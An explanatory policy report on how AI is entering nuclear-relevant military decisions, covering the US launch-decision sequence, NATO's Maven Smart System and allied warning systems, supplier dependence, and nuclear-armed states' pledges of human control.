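# International standards for AI in nuclear-relevant military decisions, and what states without nuclear weapons can do to get them

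## What is a nuclear-relevant decision, and who takes part in it?

International standards for AI in nuclear-relevant military decisions are rules on how far armed forces may rely on AI when they judge whether an attack is under way, prepare a response, or take other steps that could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Most of these rules are still proposals. According to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), as of May 2026 no legal framework required nuclear-armed states even to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before a system can take it. Several nuclear-armed states have issued statements of intent. Some governments without nuclear weapons want firmer commitments, and a number of them have a direct stake because they host radars or share warning data with a nuclear-armed ally.

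A nuclear-relevant decision is any military decision that authorises nuclear use, directly informs it, or could provoke it. Many such decisions pass through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, procedures, sensors, networks and facilities through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits the order. Public sources describe the American system in most detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that it has about 250 ground, air and space components. The armed forces added them piece by piece from the 1950s onward. The system's operators work under what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement. A president's launch order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

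### From detection to launch order

American writing on the subject usually uses the example of a Russian attack with land-based intercontinental missiles, which would take about thirty minutes to arrive. The president could fire US land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroyed them, an option planners call launch under attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) reconstructs the sequence minute by minute. Two commands handle most of the early steps: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

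| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines | Warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon receive the data |
| 4 | First report of confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | NORAD and STRATCOM warning teams |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, the president and available advisers join a conference | Pentagon command centre or STRATCOM |
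| 9–10 | Briefing on the threat, the strike options and their consequences | STRATCOM commander |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the likely targets | Warning teams |
| 10–17 | Deliberation | President, with any advisers the president consults |
| 17–17.5 | Choice of an option and proof of identity | President and Pentagon command centre |
| 18–20 | Transmission of the launch order | Pentagon command centre |
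| 20–22 | Authentication, targeting and unlocking | Missile, submarine and bomber crews |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos | Missile crews |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

Initial detection depends on satellites alone. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction that STRATCOM may since have replaced. The instruction divided the warning task into detection (picking a launch out of noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens anyone who matters to the United States) and notification of the command centres. According to the instruction, staff can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but they can never reduce the number of anomalous reports to zero.

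The warning teams then have about three minutes to state how confident they are. American practice relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that two types of sensor working on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must confirm a warning. The timing in Blair's table weakens this safeguard, because the radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, after the STRATCOM commander has briefed the president on how to strike back. Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All the King's Weapons* that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the ground systems had provided any data.

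Who joins the conference depends on how fast the situation moves. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that staff normally bring in people of increasing seniority and reach the president last, but that in a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president at once. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and about ten others should be on the line. Blair reports that some have failed to connect in time in exercises and real events, and that those who do connect only listen unless the president asks for their views. Once discussion turns to strike options, a duty officer at the Pentagon convenes a separate "decision conference" to select and authenticate an order.

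The options a president can choose from take years to prepare. Military planners start from the president's written guidance, choose targets, match weapons to them and submit the result to lawyers. The finished set goes into a "black book" that a military aide carries near the president. STRATCOM can draw up a new option during a crisis, but only a small one, since a strike with hundreds of weapons for new objectives would take too long to plan. Much of the human judgement in a launch decision therefore comes long before the alarm, and software that helps select targets in peacetime would shape what a president could choose later.

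The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's note on launch authority, although officers must refuse an illegal one. Estimates of how long the president would have to decide during an apparent attack vary. Blair allows about seven minutes of deliberation, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time staff need to establish whether the attack is real. The president would have even less time if the missiles came from submarines near the American coast, since these could arrive in half the time that land-based missiles take.

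Transmitting the order takes the least time and involves many people. The president reads out a code from a card to prove his identity, and the Pentagon command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of fifty, and each squadron has five crews of two officers. The crews "vote" to launch by turning their keys. Two crews are enough, so the other three could refuse without stopping the launch. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

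This example leaves the least time to decide, and it is probably not the most likely one. A president can also start the discussion of using nuclear weapons himself, in a regional war that has grown or a crisis with a nuclear rival, and then there is no such deadline. Kehler said that in such a case he would have first asked why the president was raising nuclear weapons at all. Even under attack, the deadline is short because the United States wants to be able to fire its silo-based missiles before it loses them. A president willing to rely on submarines, which might well survive, could wait. For that reason, critics want to give up the option of launching promptly. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders of the option reply that a president is free not to use it and that officials would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack.

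Not every nuclear-armed state follows the American sequence. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, stress that command arrangements vary with domestic politics, civil-military relations and the weapons themselves. Britain keeps its whole deterrent on submarines, so its arrangements are simpler.

### Decisions short of a launch order

A launch order depends on a long chain of decisions, including some by people far below the president. The clearest case is the judgement that a warning is real. A duty team triggers the conference by reporting high confidence instead of none. The standards for this judgement vary by mission. In the 2011 instruction, STRATCOM required near-certainty for warning of an attack on North America. For shorter-range missiles in a theatre of war, it put speed first and accepted more false reports, because the troops under attack have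 so little time. In peacetime, theatre operators must take two separate actions to release a warning message. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one, which is also a nuclear-relevant decision if the missiles belong to a nuclear-armed state.

Raising alert levels is another nuclear-relevant decision. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, which protects them and gives the president more time. An adversary that sees them take off may be unable to tell whether they are being protected or preparing to strike.

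A decision to attack with conventional weapons is also nuclear-relevant if the adversary needs the target for nuclear missions as well as conventional ones. Specialists call the use of the same sensors, networks or bases for both kinds of mission entanglement, and it is common. The hardened communications satellites that carry American nuclear orders also serve conventional forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The infrared satellites that watch for an attack on the United States also warn troops abroad of short-range missiles. A commander who destroyed such a satellite to win a conventional battle would also damage the other side's nuclear warning or communications. US defence officials have said they would regard an attack on NC3 as highly escalatory.

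### Three uses of AI

AI can be used in these decisions for pattern recognition in sensor data, for decision support, or for automated action. Pattern-recognition software learns from examples to identify a missile plume, a vehicle or a submarine. It may find faint signals sooner than a human analyst, but a model that receives only sensor feeds cannot detect when the feeds themselves are wrong. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, includes the computer vision of Project Maven among the relevant systems, although Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, has no formal place in nuclear command.

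A decision-support system sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a human who decides. People now do some of this work themselves. The STRATCOM instruction mentions "walkers", who Hayes thinks were probably watch officers moving between consoles to reconcile conflicting reports, and he sees them as a forerunner of AI support. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can also serve as decision support. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, considers them an immediate and underrated risk. An analyst may use one for a routine assessment, a colleague may build that assessment into a broader one, and the result may reach nuclear planners with no sign of where it came from. Shanahan wants any such use to be explicitly disclosed. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal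 decision procedures, but he thought it would almost certainly spread through neighbouring systems.

In automated action, software carries out an operation without waiting for a person's approval. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a nuclear launch. The idea of an automatic response predates AI, however, and doesn't require a machine. Knight-Boyle describes standing American orders, in force from 1957 to 1968, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised them after every adviser at a meeting urged him to. The more plausible danger today lies outside nuclear command. The same article describes a hypothetical AI authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war, where entanglement could make its choice of target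 a nuclear-relevant decision.

Decision support can come close to automated action. Suppose software handles every step from satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation, which the president then approves. A human is in the loop, but he has only the information the software supplied. People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt, which psychologists call automation bias. Many writers therefore prefer to speak of human control, the broader requirement that people understand, direct and can stop what a system does, though they disagree on exactly what this involves.

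### The groups of states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon States: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but do not have this status under the treaty. These nine are the nuclear-armed states, and only their leaders can authorise nuclear use.

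Umbrella states, which include Japan, South Korea, Australia and the non-nuclear members of NATO, have no nuclear weapons and rely on an ally's promise to use its own to defend them if needed. This promise, together with the arrangements that make it credible, is called extended deterrence. Umbrella states take part in nuclear-relevant decisions more than outsiders often realize. Canadian officers serve in NORAD, whose commander validates warnings for the US and Canadian governments, and one of the radars that confirm an attack is in Greenland, which is Danish territory. In a crisis, the US president may consult allies, but they cannot veto the decision.

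The remaining non-nuclear states, which are outside any nuclear umbrella, make up the large majority of the world's countries and include Austria, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. They have no part in the chain from detection to launch, though fallout and economic collapse from a nuclear war would cross their borders.

Middle powers fall on both sides of this division. A middle power is a state with real diplomatic, economic or military weight that is not a great power and, in this context, has no nuclear weapons. The term applies regardless of alignment, so it covers Japan and Canada as well as Brazil and Mexico. These states may agree that people should control nuclear decisions but disagree about whether nuclear deterrence protects them, which affects what kind of standard each will support.

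### What the different kinds of standard bind a state to

The weakest instrument is a government's unilateral statement of its own policy. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, for instance, promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. A later administration can write a different review. Such statements are occasionally legally binding. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had committed itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But a court will look for a clear intention to be bound, and governments usually word their policies to avoid showing one.

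A political declaration is a joint promise by several governments. A state that breaks it loses credibility with the others but violates no law. Because every signatory must accept the text, difficult passages can be dropped. Shanahan recalls that the US State Department's draft declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

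A UN General Assembly resolution, such as resolution 80/23 of 2025 on AI in nuclear command systems, has authority because every member state can vote on it. On matters of this kind, it is a recommendation and does not bind even the states that voted for it. In practice, it puts each government's position on the public record and gives supporters an agreed text to build on.

Technical and alliance standards specify what equipment and procedures must do, and whoever wants to connect to the network has to comply. For example, STRATCOM certifies satellite data before the data can enter its strategic or theatre warning systems, and one office controls changes to the design. A government can ignore a technical standard without breaking international law, but such a standard can constrain engineers and operators more tightly than a resolution does. The ranking from weak to strong is therefore only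 approximate.

A treaty legally binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, so its ban does not bind them. A treaty on AI would also be hard to verify, a difficulty that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers decisive. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing its code, and a determined government could disguise the code.

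## Where is AI entering the warning, command and defence systems that allies share?

Allies of the United States are bringing AI into shared military systems mainly where data from many sensors and headquarters are combined. The best-documented case is NATO, whose military command bought an AI platform from the American company Palantir in 2025 and declared it technically complete in June 2026. Less is public about North America and Asia, where governments describe some machine learning in air defence and a general wish to use more of it. No public evidence shows AI carrying out a nuclear function in any of these alliances, but several of the systems supply information that leaders would rely on in a crisis with a nuclear-armed opponent.

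### NATO's Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is software that combines data from NATO's separate command systems into one picture. It serves Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE) in Belgium. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys the alliance's computer systems, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), which gives no price, the purchase took six months from when NATO set out what it needed and was one of the fastest in the alliance's history.

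The product grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google was the project's first contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested, according to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, a 2026 report by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals. Palantir received a five-year, $480 million US Army contract in 2024, and the ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the 2024 contract was meant to bring the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. US commands around the world already used Maven heavily by the time NATO bought its own version, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).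 NATO and the United States therefore plan operations with software from the same supplier.

NCIA lists large language models, other generative AI and machine learning among the system's components, and says they help with intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and battlefield awareness. Fusion means working out which reports from different sources concern the same object or event. *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish article on Forsal.pl that draws on The Times, reports that the software follows forces on NATO's eastern flank, detects Russian movements, finds gaps in the defences and recommends which units to move. It adds that the software would also help staff select targets in a war, and that work which used to take hours can now take minutes.

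All of this is pattern recognition and decision support. NATO has not announced that Maven may attack anything without a person's approval, but the project's managers want to connect it more closely to weapons. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the project at SHAPE, told the AFCEA audience that his team was working to "connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

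*NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), SHAPE's account of the system's status, which NATO's Joint Warfare Centre republished in August 2026, says NCIA had confirmed that Maven met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements as of 22 June. A separate NATO board had cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reported the same milestone but left out the word "technical", which matters because the software was ready but was still being installed across subordinate headquarters. In March 2026 the defence publication Janes reported that Maven was running at SHAPE and at the command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, with Norfolk, Virginia, due to follow in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding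 what it can do for us".

Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's British arm, made larger claims to The Times. He said that anyone walking into SHAPE's operations centre would see Palantir on every screen, and that in a war with Russia the whole process of building a shared picture and choosing targets would depend on it. NATO's figures are more modest. By mid-2026, David's team of eight had connected fifteen other systems to Maven, and staff had built fewer than fifty applications on it. David expected hundreds of people to be building applications by the end of the year.

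There is little public evidence of how accurate Maven is, and NATO's announcements do not give an error rate. NATO used it in its exercise Steadfast Deterrence in 2026 to automate the scripting of events and the opposing side's responses. This tested how useful it is in running an exercise, but provided little evidence of whether it can recognise a real launcher in a crisis. A year earlier, a NATO official had told Janes that the alliance would demonstrate Maven at an interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it alongside other systems.

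No public document connects Maven to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which handles the alliance's nuclear policy, or to the release of American nuclear weapons, which only the American president can authorize. David said the accreditation allowed NATO to use the system "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities", but he was speaking of the classified network in general. NATO handles the nuclear information it receives from the United States and Britain under a separate marking, ATOMAL, which the announcement does not mention. Maven's indirect connection to nuclear decisions is easier to see. Russia has missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a system that tracks Russian forces in Europe will presumably track some of their launchers. SHAPE's commander also commands US forces in Europe, so his view of a crisis would reach Washington through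 the American chain of command as well.

NATO has other warning tools with narrower purposes. Since December 2024, its operational and maritime commands have run MAINSAIL around the clock to help operators notice unusual patterns that may indicate a threat to seabed cables and pipelines. NATO Allied Command Transformation has connected MAINSAIL to maritime data from SINBAD (Smart Indication and Warning, Broad Area Detection). The "warning" in SINBAD's name does not refer to nuclear attack. Such software would be more relevant to nuclear weapons if it helped locate missile submarines, but nothing public indicates that MAINSAIL does.

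Missile defence would bring AI even closer to nuclear decisions, because operators have minutes to act and may not know what warhead an incoming missile carries. NATO already has a ballistic missile defence system that includes American interceptor sites in Romania and Poland and a radar in Turkey. According to the Times report relayed by Forsal.pl, Palantir is also competing to supply software for a planned alliance-wide system that would detect and track ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The report describes a bid, so there is no system to assess yet.

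### NATO's rules for AI

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, last updated in November 2026, lists them as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the principle closest to human control, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording leaves governments considerable room. In the text reproduced by Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, AI must comply with international humanitarian law and human rights law "as applicable".

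NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, after chatbots had made generative AI a military concern. Its priorities include putting the principles into practice and making allies' AI systems work together (NATO, 2024). NATO published only a summary with few details on the day of the strategy's release, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, is the focal point for responsible use.

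None of the six principles is specific to nuclear weapons, and it is unclear how NATO applied any of them to Maven. NATO has announced that the system met the user's requirements and passed a security review. Such a review tests whether a system protects classified information, not whether an officer can trace a recommendation back to its sources, as explainability and traceability would require. NATO may well have checked this internally, but it has not published the result.

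### North America: NORAD, new radars and Golden Dome

NORAD is closer to nuclear decisions than any other shared command, because its staff judge whether North America is under attack. It watches for ballistic missile launches, which satellites and large fixed radars detect, and for aircraft and cruise missiles approaching through the atmosphere, which require a much larger and more varied set of radars. The public evidence of AI at NORAD concerns the watch for aircraft and cruise missiles.

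General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, told Congress in 2021 about Pathfinder, a project that uses machine learning to combine sensor data that the command had previously handled separately. Canada included Pathfinder in the NORAD modernisation plan it announced in 2022. The US Air Force has since begun to install a related system, Cloud-Based Command and Control, at air defence sectors in both countries. It brings hundreds of radar and other feeds onto a single display, and the Air Force says AI helps generate courses of action for commanders to choose from. These are official descriptions of the software's purpose and do not include published tests.

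Even without AI, the way radar data is processed can affect decisions to use force. In early 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the continent, NORAD adjusted its radar filters so that operators could see smaller and slower objects. Within days, American fighters shot down three unidentified objects over Alaska, Yukon and Lake Huron, with American and Canadian leaders involved in the decisions. President Biden later said the objects were most likely private or research balloons. The radars were the same, but operators now saw returns that the old settings had removed. A fusion model also filters what operators see, in a way that is harder to inspect.

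The public record indicates that AI has reached NORAD's air picture, which is nuclear-relevant because Russian bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles. The evidence is weaker for ballistic missile warning. In 2025 Shanahan saw no sign of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the system's secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude from this.

Canada's new over-the-horizon radars will add to that picture. They bounce signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, to detect aircraft and missiles far beyond the horizon. In March 2025 Canada announced it would work with Australia on a C$6 billion Arctic radar that uses technology from Australia's own network. The government chose sites in southern Ontario and planned to begin operating the radar by the end of 2029, so it was not in use in 2026. The ionosphere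 changes with the time of day and solar activity, which makes the radar's data noisy. Machine learning could help separate real tracks from clutter, but this is an inference from the technology, not a description of a known Canadian system.

Golden Dome is the American plan to defend the whole country against missiles, including with interceptors in space. President Trump ordered work on it in January 2025 and in May put the cost at $175 billion. It was still under development in 2026. The order does not assign AI a role, though companies seeking contracts have promoted AI for tracking missiles and matching interceptors to targets. The order is directly relevant to nuclear weapons because it commits the United States to guaranteeing its ability to retaliate and calls for the means to defeat missiles before launch. It also calls for more cooperation with allies on missile defence.

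Canada discussed joining Golden Dome, the American missile defence project, in 2025. In 2004 it had agreed that NORAD's warning data could be used by the American commands that run ballistic missile defence, but in 2005 it declined to take part in that defence itself. Canadian officers can therefore help determine that a missile is coming, but they have no part in deciding whether to intercept it. That division would be harder to maintain if Golden Dome combined warning and interception in one AI-aided system.

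### Linking allied forces to American command

The US armed forces are also trying to connect their sensors, headquarters and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, an effort the Pentagon calls Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The version that includes allies is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the 2022 strategy behind it, which has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to the second, where it takes in and organises information faster than staff could.

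The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the wider system, and the fifth is to improve information sharing with allies. This is the clearest official statement that the networks allies are joining should be connected to the networks that serve nuclear forces, but it does not show that AI has entered NC3. "Integration" could mean something limited, such as ensuring that nuclear orders still get through over shared communications. It could also mean that data processed by AI for a conventional commander appears on the displays of people who advise on nuclear use. The Pentagon has not said publicly which of these it has built.

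According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred NC3 systems, and many more ordinary networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. He thinks a review of AI in nuclear decisions has to cover these networks and sensors too, because an error in one system may spread to others.

CJADC2 consists of many programmes with common data standards, so an ally can't buy or refuse it as a single product. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide investment and measure progress, according to Fujimoto and Benz. The recommendation suggests that the department could not easily measure its own progress, which would be even harder for an allied government to do.

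### South Korea, Japan and Australia

South Korea has gone further than any other Asian ally in joining its conventional planning to American nuclear planning. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, South Korea and the United States set up a Nuclear Consultative Group and promised joint planning for South Korean conventional support to American nuclear operations. They approved guidelines in July 2024 and held a first tabletop exercise that summer. The full guidelines are secret. The public statements leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with the American president and do not describe any role for AI.

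AI is more likely to enter through South Korea's own forces. Under its "Kill Chain" doctrine, South Korea would strike North Korean missiles before launch if an attack appeared imminent. To do that, it must find mobile launchers quickly, and pattern recognition in satellite and drone images is well suited to the task. The defence ministry made AI central to a reform plan in 2023. A year later it created a Strategic Command to control its main conventional missiles and work with US forces on deterrence. A mistaken report of launch preparations could lead South Korea to carry out a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed state, so the decision to strike would be nuclear-relevant even if no American nuclear officer saw the report.

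Japan, South Korea and the United States have shared warning data on North Korean missiles in real time since December 2023. Japan's air defence command system connects its radars, destroyers and land-based interceptors, and two American radars in Japan also watch for missiles. In July 2024, Japan's defence ministry published an AI policy with seven priority areas, including detecting and identifying targets in radar and satellite data, analysing intelligence, and command and control. The policy describes where the ministry wants to use AI, but does not show that AI already helps to confirm missile warnings. Japan has also decided to acquire long-range missiles that can strike bases in another country, so its target detection matters more than when its forces could only intercept missiles.

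Australia's main contribution to nuclear warning is the facility at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs. It relays data from American infrared satellites, the sensors that would first detect a missile attack. Australia and the United States both staff the base and keep its software secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI processes any of the data. Australia's over-the-horizon radars instead watch for ships and aircraft to the north. In 2024 the Australian government gave the local branch of the American company Lockheed Martin a contract worth about A$500 million for an air battle management system that will combine data from many sensors. The system is for conventional defence, though Australia intends it to operate with American forces.

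### From an allied radar to a president

The following hypothetical example traces one radar detection through NATO's systems after a missile is launched from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia has stationed launchers there whose missiles can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The right-hand column gives the evidence for each step.

| Step | What happens | Documented or inferred? |
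|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | A Polish radar measures the missile's position and speed. It cannot identify the warhead. | Documented as the way such radars work |
| 2. Air defence | Polish operators check the track and share it with NATO's air command. | Documented: national radars feed NATO's integrated air defence |
| 3. Entry into Maven | The track appears at SHAPE alongside other data. | Inferred: Maven connects command systems, but NATO has not published a list of them |
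| 4. Fusion | Software links the track to images of a launcher leaving its base and to intelligence reports. | Partly documented: fusion is an official function of Maven, but this particular match is inferred |
| 5. Assessment | A language model drafts a summary for the duty staff. | Inferred: the system includes language models, but NATO has not described this use |
| 6. Command | SHAPE's commander receives a briefing and informs NATO and the Pentagon. | His two posts are documented; that the briefing draws on Maven is inferred |
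| 7. National leaders | The American president, the Polish prime minister and others consider how to respond. | Consultation is documented; whether leaders would learn of AI's part is unknown |

The president would not depend on this route alone. American satellites would probably detect the launch by its heat and send a warning through a separate system, much as dual phenomenology requires. Maven would add context, such as whether other launchers were leaving their bases and whether Russian units had dispersed as they might before a larger attack. That context may matter more than the radar track to a president who already knows that a missile is in the air.

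The weak points are steps 4 and 5. A person in step 6 sees one coherent account, although it rests on several uncertain matches. If staff at an American command used similar software and the same reports, their agreement with SHAPE might be mistaken for independent confirmation. The disclosure Shanahan asks for would help, provided a record of the sources and of the software's part in each judgement stayed with the assessment as it moved between headquarters.

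### Dependence on foreign models, chips and cloud services

An ally that uses Maven depends on Palantir for the platform and on other suppliers for the AI models, specialised chips and data centres it needs, each of which may come from a different company. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) argues that middle powers can change the form of this dependence but cannot escape it. Buying from one great power ties them to its priorities. Using several suppliers reduces their reliance on any single one, but the leading models still come from one or two countries. Countries that build their own models still depend on foreign chips. South Korea has committed $75 billion to its own AI, yet its national models run on chips made by the American company Nvidia. The article is an opinion piece and sometimes presents a possible use of leverage as an established practice, but its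 account of the supply chain is sound.

NATO has some choice of models. SHAPE says Maven can work with any of them, and names the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as examples. Both companies have released models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. An ally with the weights can keep the model on its own computers, prevent unannounced changes and test it as often as it likes, though it still may not know what data the developer used for training. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the ally can test only its answers, and the supplier may change the model between tests. NATO has not said publicly which model versions it uses or for which tasks.

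Access to a model's weights would not be enough to predict what it will do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers cannot yet explain a neural network's inner workings in a way that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The developer has the same problem. An allied inspector could therefore verify which model was running, who had access to which data and how the system performed on past cases, but could not rule out an unexpected failure on a case unlike those.

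The platform around the model raises a more ordinary problem, which is access to its code. David said that Palantir's engineers supply the software while military staff build applications on it. NATO can presumably examine the applications its own staff write, but it has not said whether it can examine Palantir's code or change it without the company. Gupta compares this with India's purchase of French Rafale fighters. France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission to make substantial changes, including adding its own weapons.

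In October 2026 the question of whether an American supplier could cut off an ally became urgent. Ukraine reported that restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped terminals from working on fast-moving platforms and interfered with its interceptor drones. Palantir then tried to reassure Europeans that NATO's AI system had no "kill switch", as Gray (2026) reported in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*. Palantir's Mosley said that neither the company nor the US government could turn the system off remotely. *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, noted that explanations of the Starshield restrictions conflicted and that a political motive was only suspected. It also noted that no independent technical study had confirmed Palantir's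 assurance.

Even if the assurance is correct, it covers only one kind of interruption. Software on a closed military network can keep running after a supplier withdraws, but it will not get updates, repairs or new models, and would gradually become less useful in a long war. Gupta describes another kind of interruption, in which a supplier slows a service or quietly substitutes an older model, then denies it. This threatens customers who reach a model over the supplier's network much more than those who run it themselves. Palantir offers installation on a customer's own servers, but Exame notes that Palantir's general descriptions of such options may not apply to NATO's contract.

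The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Gupta cites a 2025 Canadian government paper warning that storing data inside a country no longer guarantees that country's control over it. Canada is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so its concern cannot be explained by a general distrust of Washington. The risk is smaller if the customer holds the only encryption keys or runs the whole system on its own equipment.

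A supplier's own rules on military use give allies limited protection. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought to restrict the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in one case, but another court declined to suspend the designation. Gupta points out that the company at least had a legal route. A foreign defence ministry using the same model would have no comparable standing if the American government pressed the supplier to change its terms.

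European governments disagree about whether to use Palantir's products. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have adopted them, according to Forsal.pl, while France and Germany have long been wary. The Dutch parliament has since called for an alternative within two years, AFCEA reported. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reported in December that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, considers it reckless of European officials to move away from US suppliers. Karp has a commercial interest in that view, but a government that abandons a working system before a replacement is ready may leave its commanders with a poorer picture of the battlefield.

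France tested a possible replacement, an AI-aided command system called Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in 2026. German officials worry that Arcadia would only replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to internal notes described in The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. If Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, chose Arcadia, its commanders would still rely on software from a nuclear-armed ally, and the government would still have to negotiate for access to the code.

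## What have the nuclear-armed states said and promised about AI and human control?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and India have promised this only for the decision itself, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States also promise human control over the steps that inform the decision and carry it out. These are political statements that a later government could change and that outsiders cannot easily check. What they rule out in practice depends on how each country uses AI in its nuclear forces, and governments reveal little about that.

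### AI in national nuclear forces

Nuclear forces relied on automation long before the current wave of AI. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) describes how Cold War computer programs helped plan the logistics of launch orders, guided missiles and handled part of early warning. Those programs followed rules that engineers had written and became unreliable in situations the engineers had not foreseen. Deep-learning models instead learn patterns from data, which makes them much harder to inspect. The operative words of the main pledges do not distinguish between the two kinds of software.

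*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) surveys official documents and technical, media and industry reports. The best-documented American uses of AI are in building and maintaining nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warhead stockpile, released a strategy in March 2024 for using AI to simulate designs, compare inspection data with computer models and monitor the stockpile's condition. Saalman also lists aircraft to which the US armed forces may have added AI or are adding it, such as the B-52H bomber with AI-driven sensor pods.

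In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of adopting machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture. His testimony is good evidence of what the command intends, but it does not identify a warning or command system that already uses AI.

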